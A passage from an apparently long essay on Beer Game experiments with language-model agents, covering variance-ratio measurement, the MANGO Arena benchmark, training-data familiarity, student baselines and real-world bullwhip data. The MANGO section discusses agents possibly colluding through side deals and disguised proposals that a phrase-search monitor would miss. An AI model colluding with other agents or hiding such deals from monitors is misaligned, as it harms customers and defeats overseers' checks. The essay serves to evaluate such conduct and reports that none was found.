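Another weakness of the variance ratio is that it depends on how long the standard game runs. Customer demand changes only once, so its variance is 2.6 over 20 weeks and 1.6 over 36. If the factory's orders had a variance of 72 in both games, the ratio would be 28 in the shorter game and 45 in the longer one. When demand never changes, the ratio can't be calculated, and Long and colleagues then count any variance in orders as amplification.

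A team's cost also depends on when the game ends. Long and colleagues list the costs of seven student teams after 20 and 25 weeks. The team with the highest cost at week 20 had spent $7,183, which rose to $11,841 by week 25. Another team's cost rose from $6,259 to $79,879 in the same five weeks. Long and colleagues excluded that team from the 25-week average as an anomaly but kept it in the 20-week average.

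### MANGO Arena

Amar built MANGO Arena to measure ordering, rule-keeping and attempts at collusion in a single game. It adapts MANGO, a classroom game about running a factory, into a chain of four companies: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. A language model runs each company for 12 periods. Customers want 12 units per period, give or take 3, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive.

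Money works differently here than in the Beer Game. Each company starts with $2,500 and 24 units, and can't borrow. The retailer buys at $100 and sells at $120, while storage costs $1 per unit per period. Customers don't wait for missing units, so the retailer loses $20 in profit on each sale it misses, as much as it costs to store a unit for 20 periods. A company's score is its final cash plus the purchase value of its goods. Any company that fills less than 90% of the units ordered from it is disqualified.

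In half the games, a fire in period 5 destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. The shortage pressures the agents to break the rules. The program blocks and records any order that exceeds a company's cash, its supplier's capacity or the 60 units that fit on a truck.

Each company can also post one short public message per period. The rules allow companies to share information but forbid side deals involving money and agreements that hurt customers. A factory may announce how much it plans to order but may not offer the distributor a discount. These rules make cooperation easy to tell from collusion, but the line is partly arbitrary because discounts are normal in real trade and don't always hurt customers. Amar searches the messages for suspicious phrases and has a person read the ones that match.

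The pilot used three small models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) and two fixed formulas. Each played six games, three with the fire and three without, for a total of 288 decisions.

### What the pilot found about rules and orders

The models rarely broke the rules. The program blocked one order each from DeepSeek and Luna and seven from GLM, almost all because the company couldn't pay. A search of the models' messages for side deals found no matches, and a search for shared information, such as stock levels and forecasts, matched between 170 and 207 messages from each model.

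This is encouraging but limited evidence of good behavior. Amar told the agents that the game would record violations, and doesn't know how many disguised proposals the phrase search would miss. The agents also had no way to transfer money, so they could only propose a side deal.

A count of blocked orders is also a poor measure of intent. During the fire, the program blocked an average of three orders per game from a formula that copied the last order received, because the formula kept generating production orders for the supplier. It blocked seven per game from an order-up-to formula, compared with at most 1.3 from any of the models.

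All three models amplified demand, despite sharing so much information. Amar divides the variance of each company's orders by that of customer demand, so each ratio includes any amplification by companies closer to the customer. The models' ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. The copying formula's ratio stayed at about 1 or below, except at the supplier during the fire.

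Much of the amplification came from ordering in batches. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The total of 126, plus the opening stock of 24, is close to the expected customer demand of 144, so the retailer ordered about the right amount but at uneven intervals. Placing an order costs nothing in this game, so the retailer saved nothing by waiting, though it also lost little because storage is so cheap.

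Steadier orders didn't guarantee a better score. Without the fire, Luna's supplier had a ratio of 13, compared with 41 under the order-up-to formula, and Luna's factory also ordered more steadily. Luna's chain still finished with a lower total score than the formula's.

### The same demand, a different game

Amar then had Luna replay the games with the fire, using the same three sequences of customer demand and the same prompts. These are the variance ratios from both runs:

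| Demand sequence | Retailer, run 1 | Retailer, run 2 | Factory, run 1 | Factory, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's results hardly changed in the repeat, while those upstream changed greatly, much as in Long and colleagues' agent bullwhip. The apparent effect of the fire changed too. In the first round of games, the factory's average ratio was 64 without the fire and 60 with it, although some failed calls to the model had distorted the games without the fire. In the second round, the ratio was 17 without the fire and 99 with it.

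Three games are far too few to measure such an effect. The six supplier ratios in the table have an average of 61 and a standard deviation of 54. With that much variation, estimating the average to within 20 would take roughly 28 games in each condition, about as many as the 30 that Long and colleagues ran. In both rounds, however, DeepSeek and Luna always amplified more than the copying formula, and DeepSeek amplified more than the order-up-to formula at every stage.

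In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of Luna's returned no usable answer. The program treated each failure as an order for zero units and recorded it as a rule violation, which inflated both measures. Luna's calls failed because they exceeded a limit on requests per minute. DeepSeek's failed because they reached the limit on output length. After Amar tripled that limit, seven DeepSeek calls still failed because hidden reasoning used all of it. Amar now reports failed calls separately from decisions.

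### Could a model already know the answer?

Many textbooks describe the jump in customer demand from 4 to 8 cases, so a language model's training data may include it. This risk is greatest in Long and colleagues' experiments, which use the standard demand and name the game in the prompt.

If those models had learned that demand settles at 8, they used the information poorly. A player who knows this can follow Sterman's benchmark, which costs a team $204 over 36 weeks. The best average among the models was $652 over only 20 weeks, and GPT-4o mini's costs were more than twice the students'. Long and colleagues also ran games with demand fixed at 4, and the models' orders still varied between runs. That result fits either explanation, since a model that had learned the usual jump in demand might order extra in advance.

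*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* varied the demand, testing stable, seasonal and random patterns. Models that could look up supply-chain texts did better in most of them, so textbook knowledge seems to help, whether a model looks it up or remembers it. In the random pattern, customers bought between 0 and 8 cases, as in Croson and Donohue's experiment, so even this demand was already in the literature.

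However, the agents in that study were not simply repeating a memorized solution, because their orders changed with their instructions. When they saw only their own stage, those told to be cautious amplified orders the most, and those told to be risk-neutral amplified them the least.

Joo and colleagues changed the cover story, and their four models did not amplify orders in normal weather. MANGO Arena also changed the prices, delays and treatment of missing goods, and its three models amplified orders heavily. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them can't show how much familiarity with the game matters. A better test would give one model both the standard game and a disguised copy with the same structure but different names and numbers.

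### Students as the human standard

Most human scores come from students, who may be worse at managing stock than people who do it for a living. In response, Long and colleagues cite three earlier studies as finding comparable results for students and managers. One of them, Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiment, had only four usable teams of managers, who amplified orders about as often as the students did.

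Turner and colleagues studied far more managers but only six honors college teams, and the managers did no better. Together, these results provide no evidence that managers play better, but they are too imprecise to show that the groups play equally well.

A model that beats a team of managers in the Beer Game has also beaten people who lack the tools they use at work.

The choice of average matters at least as much as the choice of people. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were 33% below the student mean, but seven of the 11 student teams included in that mean had lower costs than GPT-5 mini, because a few very costly games raised the mean. Including the one team they dropped would raise the mean from $3,207 to $20,350, but the median only from $1,735 to $1,880. Their best set-up, Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap and shared demand data, had an average cost of $652,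 lower than the best student team's $696.

### Why costs from different papers do not compare

Researchers use the name "Beer Game" for games with quite different rules. The table lists some of the main versions, along with MANGO Arena:

| Version | Customer demand per period | Periods | Wait for goods, in periods | Cost per period of a unit in stock / owed | Opening stock | What players see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
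| Sterman | 4, then 8 | 36 | 4 (factory 3) | $0.50 / $1 | 12 | Own records, and others' stock on the board |
| Croson and colleagues | Always 4, announced to all | 48 | 4 (factory 3) | $0.50 / $1 | 0, or 12 in one condition | Own stage |
| Long and colleagues | 4, then 8 | 20 or 25 | 3, according to the prompt | $0.50 / $1 | 12 | Own stage, plus shared data in some runs |
| *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* | Random, 0 to 8 | 24 | 2 (factory 3) | 0.5 / 1 | 12 | Own stage, plus supplier's stock in some runs |
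| Joo and colleagues | Random, 0 to 8, known to all | 40 | 4 (factory 3) | 0.5 / 1 | 12 | Own stage and its full history |
| Amar | 12, give or take 3 | 12 | 3 | $1 / sale lost | 24 | Own stage and public messages |

Even one week of delay can make a large difference to a team's cost. With the classroom delays, a team whose players order exactly what was last ordered from them pays $408 over 20 weeks. If every stage instead waits three weeks for its orders to arrive, each uses up exactly the 12 cases it starts with before larger deliveries arrive. Each stage then has no stock and no backlog, so the team pays $156 in total, however long the game lasts.

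Long and colleagues' prompt describes a three-week wait, one week for the order and two for the delivery. Elsewhere they say the game has "2-2-2 lead times", which could mean two weeks for each. If the prompt is right, the copying team's costs would be less than a quarter of those of the researchers' best set-up.

Comparing a player's cost with the cost of fixed rules in the same version of the game is therefore more informative than the dollar figure alone. Joo and colleagues and Amar both include such rules. If every study reported the cost of copying the last order and of a well-chosen order-up-to rule, readers could at least see where a player falls between them.

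### Do real supply chains behave like the game?

In Sterman's games, the orders that reached the factory varied 28 times as much as customer demand. Real manufacturers rarely face such amplification. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into American industries with the variance of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified variance, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Demand was not much more volatile for manufacturers than for retailers.

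Seasons explain part of the difference. A toy maker that knows December will be busy can produce steadily all year, which makes its production less variable than its sales. Cachon and colleagues found that industries with highly seasonal demand tended to smooth it, while those with little seasonality tended to amplify it. As Bray and Mendelson summarize the results, 39 of 75 industries amplified demand, but 61 did so once predictable seasonal variation was removed. The Beer Game has no seasons, so it leaves out the variation that firms handle best.

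An industry total can also obscure differences among its firms, because one firm's surge may coincide with another's lull. In Bray and Mendelson's data on American companies from 1974 to 2008, about two-thirds amplified demand. The average company added 15.8% to the variance, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.16. That average fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. Companies had more than nine months' notice of the changes in demand behind 30% of the amplification, which doesn't fit the Beer Game, where players react to surprises.

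Studies with more closely matched data find larger effects. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked American suppliers to their major customers and estimated an average ratio of 1.90. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2015) found that, across 162 car models, production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales.

The ratios are much larger in daily data. *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects* (Yao, Duan and Huo, 2021) examined 487 products at a Chinese supermarket chain. The ratio for facial tissues was 24 in daily data but 3.8 in four-week totals. For potato chips it fell from 77 to 12. A shop that orders a large box every few days has very uneven daily orders, but its monthly orders may be close to its monthly sales.

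A long measuring period can therefore hide amplification. Chen and Lee (2012), in *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications*, developed formulas for how batch ordering, limited capacity and seasonality affect the measured ratio. They also found that the ratio at a European shop usually fell when measured over longer periods. For sugar, it fell from 3.0 to 2.0, but for tea bags it rose from 2.1 by week to 2.5 by fortnight before falling to 1.7 over four weeks.

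In *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio*, Ma, Huo and Duan (2024) explain such exceptions by splitting the variance into variation within each period and variation between period averages. Adding weekly figures into period totals removes the variation within periods. The ratio falls if amplification was stronger within periods than between them, and rises if it was weaker. In one made-up series, the ratio is 1.47 for single observations, 0.82 for groups of three and 2.38 for groups of four.

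By this reasoning, averaging over longer periods could make the slow swings of the Beer Game look larger relative to customer purchases. Suppose a factory's orders follow a smooth 21-week wave, while customer purchases vary independently from week to week. Quarterly averages keep about 23% of the variance in orders but only 8% of the variance in purchases, so the ratio of order variance to purchase variance roughly triples. It is therefore hard to explain low ratios in quarterly company data as the result of averaging out swings like those in the Beer Game.

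Combining data across products and shops also lowers the ratio. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* confirms this with weekly records from a consumer goods manufacturer. Some of the reduction is real, because a warehouse that serves many shops receives their combined orders, and one shop's large order often arrives when another's is small. A Beer Game wholesaler has only one customer, so nothing offsets the swings in that customer's orders.

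The value of steadier orders is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues estimate that lowering the ratio by 1 would save the supermarket chain $26 in inventory and prevent 0.15 days of empty shelves per product per year. They also cite a study that found no relationship between a firm's amplification and its operating margin. Lower variance in the Beer Game is therefore weak evidence that a player would save a real company money.
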